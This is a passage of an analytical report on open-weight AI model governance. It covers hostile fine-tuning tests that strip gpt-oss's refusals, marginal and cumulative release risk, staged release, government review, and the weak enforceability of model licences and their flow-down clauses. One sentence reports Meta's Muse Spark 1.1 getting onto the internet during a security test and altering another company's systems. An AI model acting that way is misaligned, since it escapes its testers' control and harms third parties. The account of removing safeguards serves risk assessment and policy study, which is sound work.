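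Only one person has to remove a safeguard. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip a model of its safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. If removing a safeguard costs $100, only the first person pays, so the safeguard has to withstand the most capable person who is willing to share the result.

The group in case D, which wants to kill a great many people, has money and its own hardware, so a cost of $100 would not deter it. Filtering would hinder the group only if it lacked good data or the skill to use that data. Some groups might fit that description, and filtering takes less than 1% of training compute, so it is worth doing to hinder them. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of such techniques as a gap in the evidence, so a provider that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can't count on filtering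 to make it safe.

### Testing for the worst case

A provider needs to know what a model can do if its safeguards are removed. Ordinary safety tests don't measure this. For example, the published version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before the company released it. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could not train such a model from scratch but could train this one much further. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and data from experts, and another on cybersecurity exercises in which it had to break into a practice system.

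The biology version of gpt-oss improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It did slightly better than o3, OpenAI's leading hosted model at the time, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse on the rest. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's best open-weight model.

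Training gpt-oss on cybersecurity made little difference. The model already answered cybersecurity requests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the larger simulated break-ins without hints. OpenAI cited these results as one reason for releasing gpt-oss.

The test probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to existing dangers, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give rival open-weight models the same hostile training. But it may have understated what gpt-oss could do, because the training data was limited and the software around the model was simple, while real attackers can keep improving both for years after release. A test from August 2025 also can't show that newer models are safe. By June 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same software vulnerabilities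 that had led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5.

Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. This is unfortunate because these tests are among the few controls that become more valuable as safeguards get weaker. The UK AI Security Institute ranks data filtering and audits with full access to the weights as the two most important techniques for open-weight models. Such audits allow outsiders to run hostile fine-tuning tests.

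### Marginal risk and cumulative risk

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss rested partly on its marginal risk, meaning the risk it would add to that from models already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* shows how this can differ from a model's absolute ability. On questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model, but DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, which people could already download, had similar scores.

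The estimate of what publishing a model adds to attackers' abilities depends on the baseline. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and with a version of o3 whose refusals they had removed, to represent what a clever attacker might get out of it. Other open-weight models belong in the baseline because nobody can take them back. A hosted model belongs there only to the extent that attackers can get past its safeguards, and its host can still improve those safeguards or withdraw the model. If a provider treats every ability of a hosted model as already available to attackers, it will underestimate what publication adds.

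Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose developers agree to publish any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best existing open-weight model on a test of dangerous abilities, and that serious danger begins at 80. If the best open-weight model now scores 50, ten releases can take the score to 80 without anyone breaking the rule, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

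Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. In the example, that could mean refusing to release any model that scores above 70. But a fixed limit works only if it stops the first developer who reaches it, because once one model above 70 is available, holding back another with the same score prevents little. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review how far abilities have risen across releases, which would at least show the trend before anyone crosses the limit.

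### Why open weights need a lower threshold

Many developers set thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra precautions or stop a release. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should reach its threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. Simple arithmetic shows why. The harm that a model adds each year is roughly

**n × s × u × h**

where n is the number of people who try to misuse it, s is the share who get past the safeguards, u is how much the model raises each one's chance of success, and h is the harm if they succeed. Suppose a host's filters and account bans stop 95% of attempts, so that s is 0.05. Publishing the weights raises s to nearly 1, and the same model does about 20 times as much expected harm. To keep harm at the old level, u would have to be 20 times smaller. Publication probably raises n too, because a host turns some people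 away and others stay away for fear that it will report them.

Nobody knows the true values, and a poorly protected hosted model might already have an s close to 1, but the direction is still clear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement from an international meeting of AI safety researchers, warns that some models might enable acute misuse if developers publish the weights, even with safeguards.

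Tse and colleagues also consider how well society can withstand misuse. Better software security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA would make misuse less likely to succeed or less harmful, so a country with good defences could accept more capable open-weight models. Publishing a model can also improve those defences, because defenders can adapt it. Whether this lowers the total risk depends on who makes use of the model faster, defenders or attackers.

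### Releasing in stages

A provider can widen access to a model in stages before publishing its weights. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because it was worried about dual use, the possibility that the same abilities could serve both defence and attack. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered the model through a programming interface. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

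This account comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI. They don't say what the partners found, or whether any finding could have stopped the release. Staging is useful mainly because problems can surface while the provider can still fix them for everyone, and because defenders get time to patch their software. Those advantages end at the last stage. When Z.AI published the weights, it lost the same powers over GLM-5.3 that it would have lost by publishing them in the first week.

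In November 2026 the same authors, from Z.AI and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, proposed that developers sort models into three zones before release.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people strip the safeguards or train the model for harm | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted researchers or approved uses, or hosts the model while it considers publishing |
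| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends release and evaluates the model again |

Open-weight models differ most from hosted ones in the yellow zone. A host can manage a moderately dangerous model with customer checks and filters, but these can't be enforced once the weights are published, so the authors would restrict access to such a model in some way.

If a developer rates a model green, publishes it, and later decides it should have been rated red, the scheme can't help much. The developer then has to rely on platforms and defenders.

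The scheme also relies on developers' judgement to sort models. Tse and colleagues accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model, and a company that earns goodwill or revenue by publishing a model has a reason to rate it green. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. They added that when Meta published the weights of its most advanced models that year, it released no assessment of them under its own safety framework.

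### Review by governments

Governments could settle such disagreements by reviewing models before release. Some official bodies already describe restricting the release of open weights as one of the strongest available safeguards, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, but they have no clear procedure for deciding when to do it.

Conner describes a June 2026 US executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to MacCarthy, the framework apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies campaigned in their defence. The details are hard to check; in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

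If MacCarthy is right, the exclusion is backwards, because the government would review models that their providers can correct or withdraw but skip the ones they can't. Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test because of an outside tester's mistake, and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2.

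US law also offers little to back up a review. In January 2025 the government issued a rule requiring export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but the rule exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) concludes that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

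China may be moving towards more control. At a court roundtable in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of regulation. Developers of basic models would only have to register them. Frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls. Developers would not normally publish models that bear directly on national security. In July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster explained the idea to the public. China's commerce ministry has also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on the most advanced models. As of August, none of this had become law.

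Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not decided whether to do so. Open models bring Chinese companies customers and prestige, and the government let Moonshot publish the weights of its powerful Kimi K3 in July. Officials may also believe they have time, because American companies are ahead and will probably encounter any new danger first. China could then stop its own developers before they published anything similar.

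This is a reasonable plan for dangers that become obvious early. It would work less well if the first sign of trouble were an attack using a model that a Chinese company had already published, because officials could then stop only the next release.

### When rivals publish anyway

The most common objection to withholding weights is that it's futile, because if one company withholds its weights, another will publish a similar model, and a ban in one country will only stop the people who obey it. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng's version of this argument and replies that governments ban guns and many other things despite knowing that some people will break the law. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run models on rented servers, and a US ban can cover both the platforms and the servers.

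The comparison with guns is only partly convincing, because a model, unlike a smuggled gun, can be copied a million times. But the size of the most capable open-weight models would make a ban more effective. They can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, according to Webster, so many of the people who can download them can't run them without a cloud company. A ban would therefore deter casual users and some criminals. It would do much less against the group in case D, which owns its hardware, and almost nothing about smaller models that run on an ordinary computer.

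A provider whose model is well ahead of every open-weight rival can't argue that withholding it is futile, because nobody has published an equivalent. The value of withholding it depends on how long rivals take to catch up.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones in general ability. Webster reports a consensus in Silicon Valley that leading Chinese open models are roughly six months behind. The gap may be different in cybersecurity. A US and British government analysis that Webster cites found recent Chinese models significantly behind the top American ones at offensive work. It also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting such work.

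A leading provider that withholds its weights delays public access to a comparable model by about six months to a year, assuming its rivals keep publishing theirs. This delay is a smaller benefit than permanent prevention, but it can still be very useful. If the model is good at finding software flaws, defenders can use it during those months to find and patch them before attackers have anything as good. Half a year helps much less against a biological threat because treatments take so long to develop. To replace withholding, a mechanism applied after release would have to prevent as much harm during the same months, when the new model's abilities would be least familiar and defences against them weakest.

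Gomes raises a different objection, which is that restriction moves risk to places where nobody is watching. People who can't get a model through a monitored service may turn to smuggled hardware, foreign providers or unapproved tools. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia's advanced chips past US export controls between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited.

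These examples show that people evade restrictions, but they concern chips and office software. Neither shows what happens when a provider withholds a model's weights, or whether the lost visibility does more harm than the restriction prevents. The loss is also smaller than the objection suggests, because a provider can't see what people do with weights it has published, so withholding them doesn't reduce what it can see. Oversight falls only when someone leaves a monitored service for an unmonitored model.

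Restrictions do push people, not only criminals, to use models without supervision. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2 during the July break-in. Gomes's argument is specifically about restrictions that leave people no supervised alternative, and Hugging Face had none. A provider could have served Hugging Face without releasing its weights, by giving vetted defenders a hosted version with fewer safeguards.

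## Whether licence and contract terms can be enforced

Providers that publish model weights often attach rules on how the model may be used. A rule against fraud costs far less than filtering the training data, and it doesn't make the model worse for honest users. But it can replace a pre-release control only if people obey it, and anyone who already intends to break the law probably won't unless the provider can enforce it.

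### Licences, contracts and use policies

A copyright licence is permission from a copyright owner to do something that copyright law would otherwise forbid, such as copying or adapting a program. People who copy outside its terms infringe the copyright, even if they signed nothing and got the file from someone other than the owner. A licence can be enforced this way only if somebody owns a copyright in the file.

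A contract is an exchange of promises. It doesn't depend on copyright, but both sides have to agree to it, and it binds only them. If a student promises a provider not to use a model for fraud and then gives a friend a copy, that promise doesn't bind the friend.

An acceptable use policy is a provider's list of forbidden uses. It is binding only if a licence makes obeying it a condition of permission to use the model, or if the user agrees to it in a contract. A provider that hosts its model can enforce the policy without going to court. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) describe how OpenAI banned the account of a developer whose chatbot imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. A provider that has published its weights has no account to ban, so it has to rely on the law to enforce its policy.

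### What common licences forbid

Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive open-source licences written for ordinary software. Both let anyone use, change and sell the work. MIT requires people to keep the copyright notice and licence text with every copy, and Apache also requires them to mark the files they have changed. Neither restricts what the work is used for, so someone who uses a model for fraud does not breach the licence if they meet these conditions.

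Responsible AI licences add a list of forbidden uses. One of them, OpenRAIL-M, came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. It forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, and it has a flow-down clause that requires each recipient to impose the same restrictions on the next.

Meta's Llama licence includes an acceptable use policy, and the terms have changed between versions. The Llama 2 licence barred users from using the model or its outputs to improve a rival language model. The Llama 3.1 licence dropped that rule but required every derivative's name to begin with "Llama". The acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids intentionally removing safety measures.

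The table applies these terms to the four cases.

| Conduct | Apache 2.0 or MIT | OpenRAIL-M | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital uses the model to suggest drug doses (case A) | No breach | Probably a breach | No breach if the staff are licensed to practise |
| A start-up weakens the safeguards by accident (case B) | No breach | No breach | No breach, because the removal wasn't intentional |
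| An uploader strips the safeguards and shares the result (case C) | No breach | No breach if the use restrictions stay attached | Breach |
| Someone uses the model for fraud or a deadly attack (cases C and D) | No breach of the licence, though a serious crime | Breach | Breach |

OpenRAIL-M is stricter with the hospital than with the uploader. Its ban on medical advice applies no matter how carefully the hospital tests the model, and Henderson and Lemley think blanket bans like this may do harm if they become common. None of the licences covers the start-up, because they were written to address misuse and the start-up has only made a mistake.

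### What the most popular models carry

Most popular models come with no forbidden uses. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Permissive licences covered 61.4% of them, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Only 106 models (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy. Of those, 89 had the policy in a custom licence, and the other 17 were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy.

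Another 75 models had no explicit licence, so nobody has clear permission to copy them if weights are subject to copyright. If weights aren't subject to copyright, anyone may do as they like with these models.

A permissive licence and a use policy can contradict each other. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 96 of the 500, and most of them carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but Alibaba has also announced a usage policy that restricts how people may use them. Chae and colleagues did not count this policy because neither the licences nor the model cards (the descriptions that accompany models on the platform) mention it. Counting it would raise the share of models with a policy to about 40%, but it is unlikely to bind people who never see it when they download a model.

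Even a Qwen user who has read the usage policy has a good defence. The Apache licence grants broad rights without restricting what the work is used for, and its full list of conditions for passing the work on doesn't include obeying a usage policy. The provider can't add a use restriction to the licence and still call it open source, because the Open Source Initiative's definition rules out discrimination against any field of activity. A provider could ask each person to accept the policy as a separate agreement before downloading. That agreement might bind the person who accepted it, but anyone they passed the model to would get only the Apache licence.

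### Whether anyone owns the weights

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that even a well-written licence may be unenforceable because providers probably don't own a copyright in their models' weights.

US copyright protects only what humans create. In 2023 the Copyright Office compared writing a prompt for an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, because the client describes the picture but someone else decides how to make it. Henderson and Lemley think training is similar, since engineers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the model's billions of weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a court could well treat weights as one of these because all they do is turn inputs into outputs.

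One objection is that courts protect compiled software, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though nobody writes them by hand and few people can read them. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates a program a person wrote, whereas weights are not a translation of anything a person wrote. This is a good reply, but no court had settled the question when they wrote, and a judge might see more creativity than they do in the choice of training data and the shaping of a model's behaviour.

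Providers' other possible claims to ownership look weaker. A provider might argue that the weights are a compressed form of its training data and that it owns the copyright in the collection. But most of the data belongs to other people, and AI companies are unlikely to want to make an argument that would help the authors and publishers who are suing them, accusing them of storing copies of their work. The software that runs a model probably qualifies for copyright, but users can run the same weights with different software.

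The best precedent for providers is *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. Robert Jacobsen had published model-railway software under an open-source licence, and a company copied parts of it without giving the credit that the licence required. In 2008 a US appeals court ruled that the licence's terms were enforceable conditions of the copyright permission, with no signature or payment needed. The case concerned code that people had written, so it helps model providers only if weights are also copyrightable.

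Even then, copyright wouldn't make every term enforceable. American courts separate conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from covenants, which are promises about something else and can be enforced only as a contract. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court required that, for a copyright claim, the broken term be connected to the rights that copyright gives. A ban on publishing a model without its safeguards would probably qualify, since it limits how people adapt and copy the work, but a ban on defrauding pensioners probably wouldn't. So in case C the copyright owner might have a copyright claim against the uploader, if anyone could identify them, but not against the fraudsters.

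All this is American law. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about copyright in weights under Canadian and EU law.

### Who has agreed

If there is no copyright, the provider needs a contract. American courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts by ticking a box or clicking a button, but not terms that are only available through a link on a website. Many sign-up pages fall in between because they mention the terms next to the button. Meta and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, now make people click to accept the terms before downloading weights from the official pages.

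But people can also get the models outside the official pages. Others regularly re-upload them with the terms altered or missing, and a person who downloads one of these copies hasn't agreed to the provider's terms. Open-weight licences usually allow sharing, so the provider usually can't sue the original downloader just for sharing the file. Courts are also reluctant to enforce restrictions that follow an object from one owner to the next. Henderson and Lemley note that the restrictions courts have accepted were generally attached to a specific piece of property, such as a copy of a program, and it is doubtful that weights are anyone's property in the relevant sense.

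### When copyright law displaces a contract

Even if the user clicked to accept the terms, the contract may still fail because of preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. In the United States, copyright is federal law and contract is state law. The Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, even for material that copyright doesn't protect. This makes sense because Congress left ideas, facts and methods free for everyone to copy, and that choice would mean little if a company could take ownership of them by posting terms on a website.

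American courts disagree about how far the rule applies to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago held that an ordinary contract isn't equivalent to copyright, because it binds only the people who agreed to it. Many courts have followed that decision. The appeals court in New York took a stricter view in 2022, when it ruled against Genius, a lyrics website that had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the songs, and the court held that it was using a contract to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law.

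In a 2024 case that went further, the social media company X sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. Judge William Alsup, in California, ruled that copyright law displaced X's claims because X was trying to build a private copyright system out of terms it imposed on hundreds of millions of people. He added that the case did not involve a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties.

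The most vulnerable terms in a model licence are bans on training a competing model, since they control how people copy and adapt material that the provider doesn't own. A ban on fraud or impersonation has a better chance because it concerns what users do to other people. Henderson and Lemley think such terms could survive if they are narrow and specific, although Judge Alsup's reasoning might threaten even these. They also expect companies to enforce their bans on competition long before their bans on misuse, because competition costs them money.

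### What a provider could win

A provider that overcame all these difficulties might still win very little. Damages for breach of contract compensate the party that was promised something. If a fraudster uses a free model to steal a pensioner's savings, the provider has lost almost nothing, and the pensioner has no contract with the fraudster, though the pensioner might be able to sue somebody under other laws. A court could order the fraudster to stop using the model, but the order wouldn't affect anyone else's copy.

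Henderson and Lemley find little help in other laws. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that people don't break the federal anti-hacking statute merely by misusing something they are allowed to access, so stripping the safeguards from a model on one's own computer is unlikely to count as hacking. In the Copyright Office's view, getting round a model's guardrails doesn't violate the ban on breaking digital locks. Trade secret law doesn't cover published weights because they aren't secret.

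There are few known attempts to enforce these terms. In 2023 Meta sent takedown notices to people hosting unofficial copies of Llama, but it gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices. As of their 2025 article, Henderson and Lemley knew of no provider that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms. Stable Diffusion would have been an ideal test, since its licence forbids harassment and people openly use modified versions to make fake nude images of real women. The article describes a lawsuit over such images that didn't rely on the licence, in which the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of several websites in 2024 under California's unfair competition law.

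Providers have reasons besides expense not to sue. AI companies train their models on material from websites, some of which forbid this in their own terms. If a company persuaded a court to enforce its terms of use against a fraudster, those websites could use the precedent against it.

The best argument for these licences is that they can work without a lawsuit. A hospital's lawyers will read the terms and tell the hospital to follow them, if only to avoid litigation that it would probably win. Individuals often feel bound by contracts that no court would enforce. This benefit is real and costs little, but it comes mostly from people who were already trying to behave well. The terms can also discourage safety research. Llama 3.2's ban on removing safeguards, for example, has no exception for researchers testing how easily they can be removed.

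Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures, not companies, should decide which uses of AI to forbid. California has tried a mixture of the two.

### California's duty to revoke

The California AI Transparency Act, which deals with fake images, video and audio, requires providers to put a hidden mark, called a latent disclosure, in what their systems generate so that people can check where it came from. Anyone who has a model's weights might remove the marking function, so the legislature also wrote rules for licensees.

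The original version of the Act, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, said a provider had to require every licensee by contract to keep the function working. A provider that learned a licensee had disabled it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. The legislature postponed the Act's start from January to 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

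The duty to revoke lasted just over eight weeks. On 30 September 2026 California enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately and replaced it, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), the procedure is now as follows:

1. When it grants a licence, the provider tells the licensee about its duties under the Act.
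2. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours either to end the licensee's permission or to send a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using and sharing it, including any copies and modified versions, and to tell the provider which it has done.
4. If the licensee doesn't reply, or replies that it has done neither, the provider reports it to the state's Attorney General.

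The new version relies much less on private agreements. A June draft, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), still required providers to put certain terms in their licences. Under the final law, providers only have to pass on information, and the statute itself imposes the licensee's duty. This avoids most of the copyright and preemption problems, because California doesn't need to own the weights to regulate what people do with them.

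The change also avoids a contradiction with Apache 2.0, whose copyright permission is irrevocable. Under the original Act, a provider that had released an image model under Apache could have had a legal duty to revoke the licence. The provider can now send a notice instead.

### What revocation does to a file

Downloaded weights work just as well after a provider revokes the licence. Revocation can change only the holder's legal position. If the weights are subject to copyright, anyone who keeps copying them becomes an infringer. If they aren't, and the holder never agreed to a contract, the holder never needed the provider's permission and loses nothing.

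The original Act filled this gap by requiring licensees to stop after a revocation. SB 1000 instead requires them to stop after the notice, and the provisions on licensees no longer specify what a licensee must do when a provider ends their permission without one. A notice may now have more legal effect than a revocation.

Only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can seek the penalty, which is $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a new violation for a provider, but the clause establishing this doesn't mention licensees. That omission may matter less because SB 1000 also removed the threshold of a million monthly users, so a licensee that offers its own version to the public in California may now count as a provider.

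A company that sells an image generator under its own name would probably comply, repairing or withdrawing the product within a week of the provider discovering the problem. But according to the CalMatters text, the provider need not monitor or investigate its licensees, so a provider that never checks will rarely have to act. The provider also has no obligations when the licensee isn't identifiable, which excludes the anonymous uploader in case C. And the law covers images, video and audio but not text, so it wouldn't apply to the fraudsters' written messages even if they were identified.

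Enforcement may be easier against hosting platforms. From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, as amended in 2025, will bar them from knowingly offering systems that don't add the mark.

### Signed contracts

Private transfer removes several of these obstacles. The developer knows the customer's name and address, and the customer has signed a contract, so nobody can dispute that it agreed. Preemption is also a smaller risk. Judge Alsup left negotiated contracts out of his preemption ruling, and Henderson and Lemley suggest that courts which now protect contracts in general might one day protect only traditional signed ones. A promise to pay for the model further reduces the risk of preemption.

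A provider can then ask for promises that would be pointless in a public licence.

| Clause | What the customer promises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use limits | To use the model only for agreed purposes | The provider may not learn of a breach |
| No onward transfer | To keep the weights and any derivatives to itself | One leak can put copies out of reach |
| Testing | To repeat agreed safety tests after every modification | The tests may miss the fault |
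| Notice | To report faults, misuse and leaks by a deadline | The customer has to notice them first |
| Agreed damages | To pay a fixed sum for certain breaches | Courts may refuse a sum that looks like a punishment |
| Indemnity | To cover the provider's losses if other people sue it | The customer may not have the money |

The clause on agreed damages is useful because a provider can rarely prove how much a breach has cost it. The ban on onward transfer can also help keep the weights a trade secret, provided they are shared only under a duty of secrecy. Trade secret law can apply to some people who never signed a contract, such as a rival that knowingly buys a leaked copy. The protection ends once the weights are so widely held that they are no longer secret.

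Indemnities are less useful for safety than they look. An indemnity decides which party bears a loss. If the customer bears it, the customer may be more careful, which helps when the customer controls the risk, as the hospital in case A does when it tests doses. But the provider may also be less careful, and if the fault was in the original weights, the cost falls on the party that was less able to prevent it. A sensible contract would make the hospital responsible for its own fine-tuning and the provider responsible for the model it delivered.

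Contract terms also depend on bargaining power. A large bank can refuse a clause requiring it to report faults to the provider, and a provider that badly wants the sale may drop the clause. People outside the contract, including the hospital's patients, have no say in its terms. The provider also has to find out whether the customer is keeping its promises, which usually requires a right to inspect.

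### The furniture start-up under both arrangements

If the start-up in case B downloaded the original under Apache 2.0, it broke no term by publishing its weakened model, and the provider has no claim against it. A Llama licence would make little difference. The start-up would have to give its model a name beginning with "Llama" and pass on the terms, but it wouldn't have to check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. The provider might discover the problem and write to the start-up, which would probably take the model down because it has customers and a reputation to protect. People who had already downloaded the model would keep it, and many would never hear about the letter.

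Now suppose the start-up received the weights by private transfer. Before delivery, it promised to rerun the provider's refusal tests after each round of fine-tuning, to report any serious drop within two days, and not to publish the fine-tuned model. After the furniture training, it finds that the model refuses 60% of the dangerous requests in the test, down from 95%. It reports this, and the provider suggests adding examples of refusals to the training data or putting a filter in front of the model. Because no one outside the start-up has a copy of the fine-tuned model, the repair fixes every copy.

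The testing clause and the ban on publication provide nearly all the protection here. An indemnity would have added little, because a start-up with few assets couldn't pay for a large harm.

The contract can still fail. If the start-up skips the test, it is in breach, but the provider may not find out until someone complains. If the start-up publishes the model anyway, the provider can sue it and perhaps some of the people who knowingly took a copy, but the provider can't get all the copies back.

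For a customer like this, a contract can partly make up for refusal training's lack of durability, but only while the provider keeps the weights off the public internet, which is itself a control set before release. If the start-up could download the same weights for free, it would have little reason to sign.

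## Whether restrictions survive copying and modification

Unlike a signed contract with a known customer, a public licence has to apply to strangers who pass the model on to one another. Providers rely on flow-down clauses for this. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) quotes a typical one from Google's Gemma licence, which requires anyone who passes on Gemma or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement.

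Licence restrictions carry over to new versions of a model only if everyone who shares a version repeats them. When a developer fine-tunes a model or merges it with another, the new weights automatically retain most of what the original could do. But the restrictions are in a licence file or on the model's page, and whoever uploads the new version has to add them again. If one person forgets, people who build on that version may never learn that the restrictions existed.

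Even if nine in ten developers repeated the terms at each step of copying or modification, fewer than half of the models seven steps from the original would still carry them.

### Two million repositories

Developers preserve restrictions much less often than nine times in ten. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, traced restrictions across Hugging Face as of October 2025, when it had 2,142,823 public model repositories.

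To work out which models came from which, they read the fields where uploaders name a base model and searched the models' descriptions and names for other clues, such as a suffix that marks a compressed version. They found 1,033,781 links between a model and its direct parent. On a sample of 417 repositories, they compared their links with those GPT-5 found in the same material, and about 94% of each set appeared in the other.

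Xu and colleagues also wrote a program to recognise restrictive licences. It searched for prohibitions, references to a use policy, and harmful uses, such as surveillance or malware, named close to a prohibition. They tested it on 200 licences that GPT-5 and a human annotator had classified. It found 91% of the restrictive licences, and 96% of the licences it flagged were restrictive. They then traced the descendants of the 1,916 restricted models that had no parent, for up to ten steps, which gave them 133,812 models.

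The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. If the fitted curve starts at 100%, the share after h steps is

**0.5^(h / 1.31)**

This comes to about 59% after one step, 20% after three and 2.5% after seven. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all lost restrictions quickly, though at somewhat different rates.

Xu and colleagues separately measure the auditable proportion, the share of models whose licence status an outsider could work out from public evidence. A model fails the audit if it has no recognisable licence, if one of its ancestors has none, or if it merges restricted and unrestricted models without enough information to reconcile them. After one step, 38% of models pass. The proportion is above half at some points over the next three steps, then falls to 26% after six steps and 9% after seven.

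The auditable proportion can be lower or higher than the share of models that keep their restrictions. A model may still display a restriction but fail the audit because another of its ancestors has no licence. Another may pass after losing the restriction because its record is complete and plainly permissive. The retention share also includes a model once for every line of descent, while the auditable proportion includes each model only once.

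The paper's "governance horizon" is the first step at which no more than 20% of descendants pass the audit. This is step seven, where at least 80% of models can't be audited from public evidence. The horizon depends on the chosen cut-off, and with a cut-off of 40% it would be step one.

The first modification also matters more in practice, because few people use models further from the original. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models two or more steps from an original. Many people use models whose first modifier forgot to include the licence.

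Xu and colleagues point out that legal duties don't expire after seven steps. If the original terms were enforceable, they may still bind a developer who found the model on a page that didn't mention them, though the developer has no easy way to find out.

### From models to applications

Most people use AI models through applications built on them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, linked popular models to about 136,000 software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. When a model had a licence written for AI models, such as OpenRAIL or Llama's, only 0.4% of links led to an application that also had a licence of this kind.

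Across all licences, Jewitt and colleagues judged that 35.5% of the links (128,568 of 362,424) dropped restrictive clauses. This figure depends heavily on which licences are considered compatible. The violation rate for the same links was 3.2% under the European Commission's compatibility rules and 1.1% under an earlier research team's rules. Jewitt and colleagues have a good reason to prefer their own rules, because the others were designed for ordinary software and largely miss the use restrictions in AI licences.

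Even so, many of these links may be lawful. An application can have its own licence as long as it includes the model's original terms. The study also identified applications by looking for code that loads a model by name, so many of them may contain no copy of the weights and instead fetch them from Hugging Face, where the original licence is still displayed. It is debatable whether the developer of such a program has passed on the model.

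A later audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset through a model to an application. Where every party had declared a licence, 4.2% of links from models with AI-specific licences kept that category, ten times the earlier figure. The samples differ, though, because this audit included only models that declare their training data. Of the 321 licensed applications built on StarCoder, a model that writes code, 314 dropped its licence category. About a quarter of all chains with a licensed model ended in an application with no declared licence.

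Copyleft licences, which require derivatives to carry the same licence, did much better in the 2026 audit, surviving 39% of the links from models to applications. Programmers have used these licences for decades and have tools that check for them.

### Neglect or defiance

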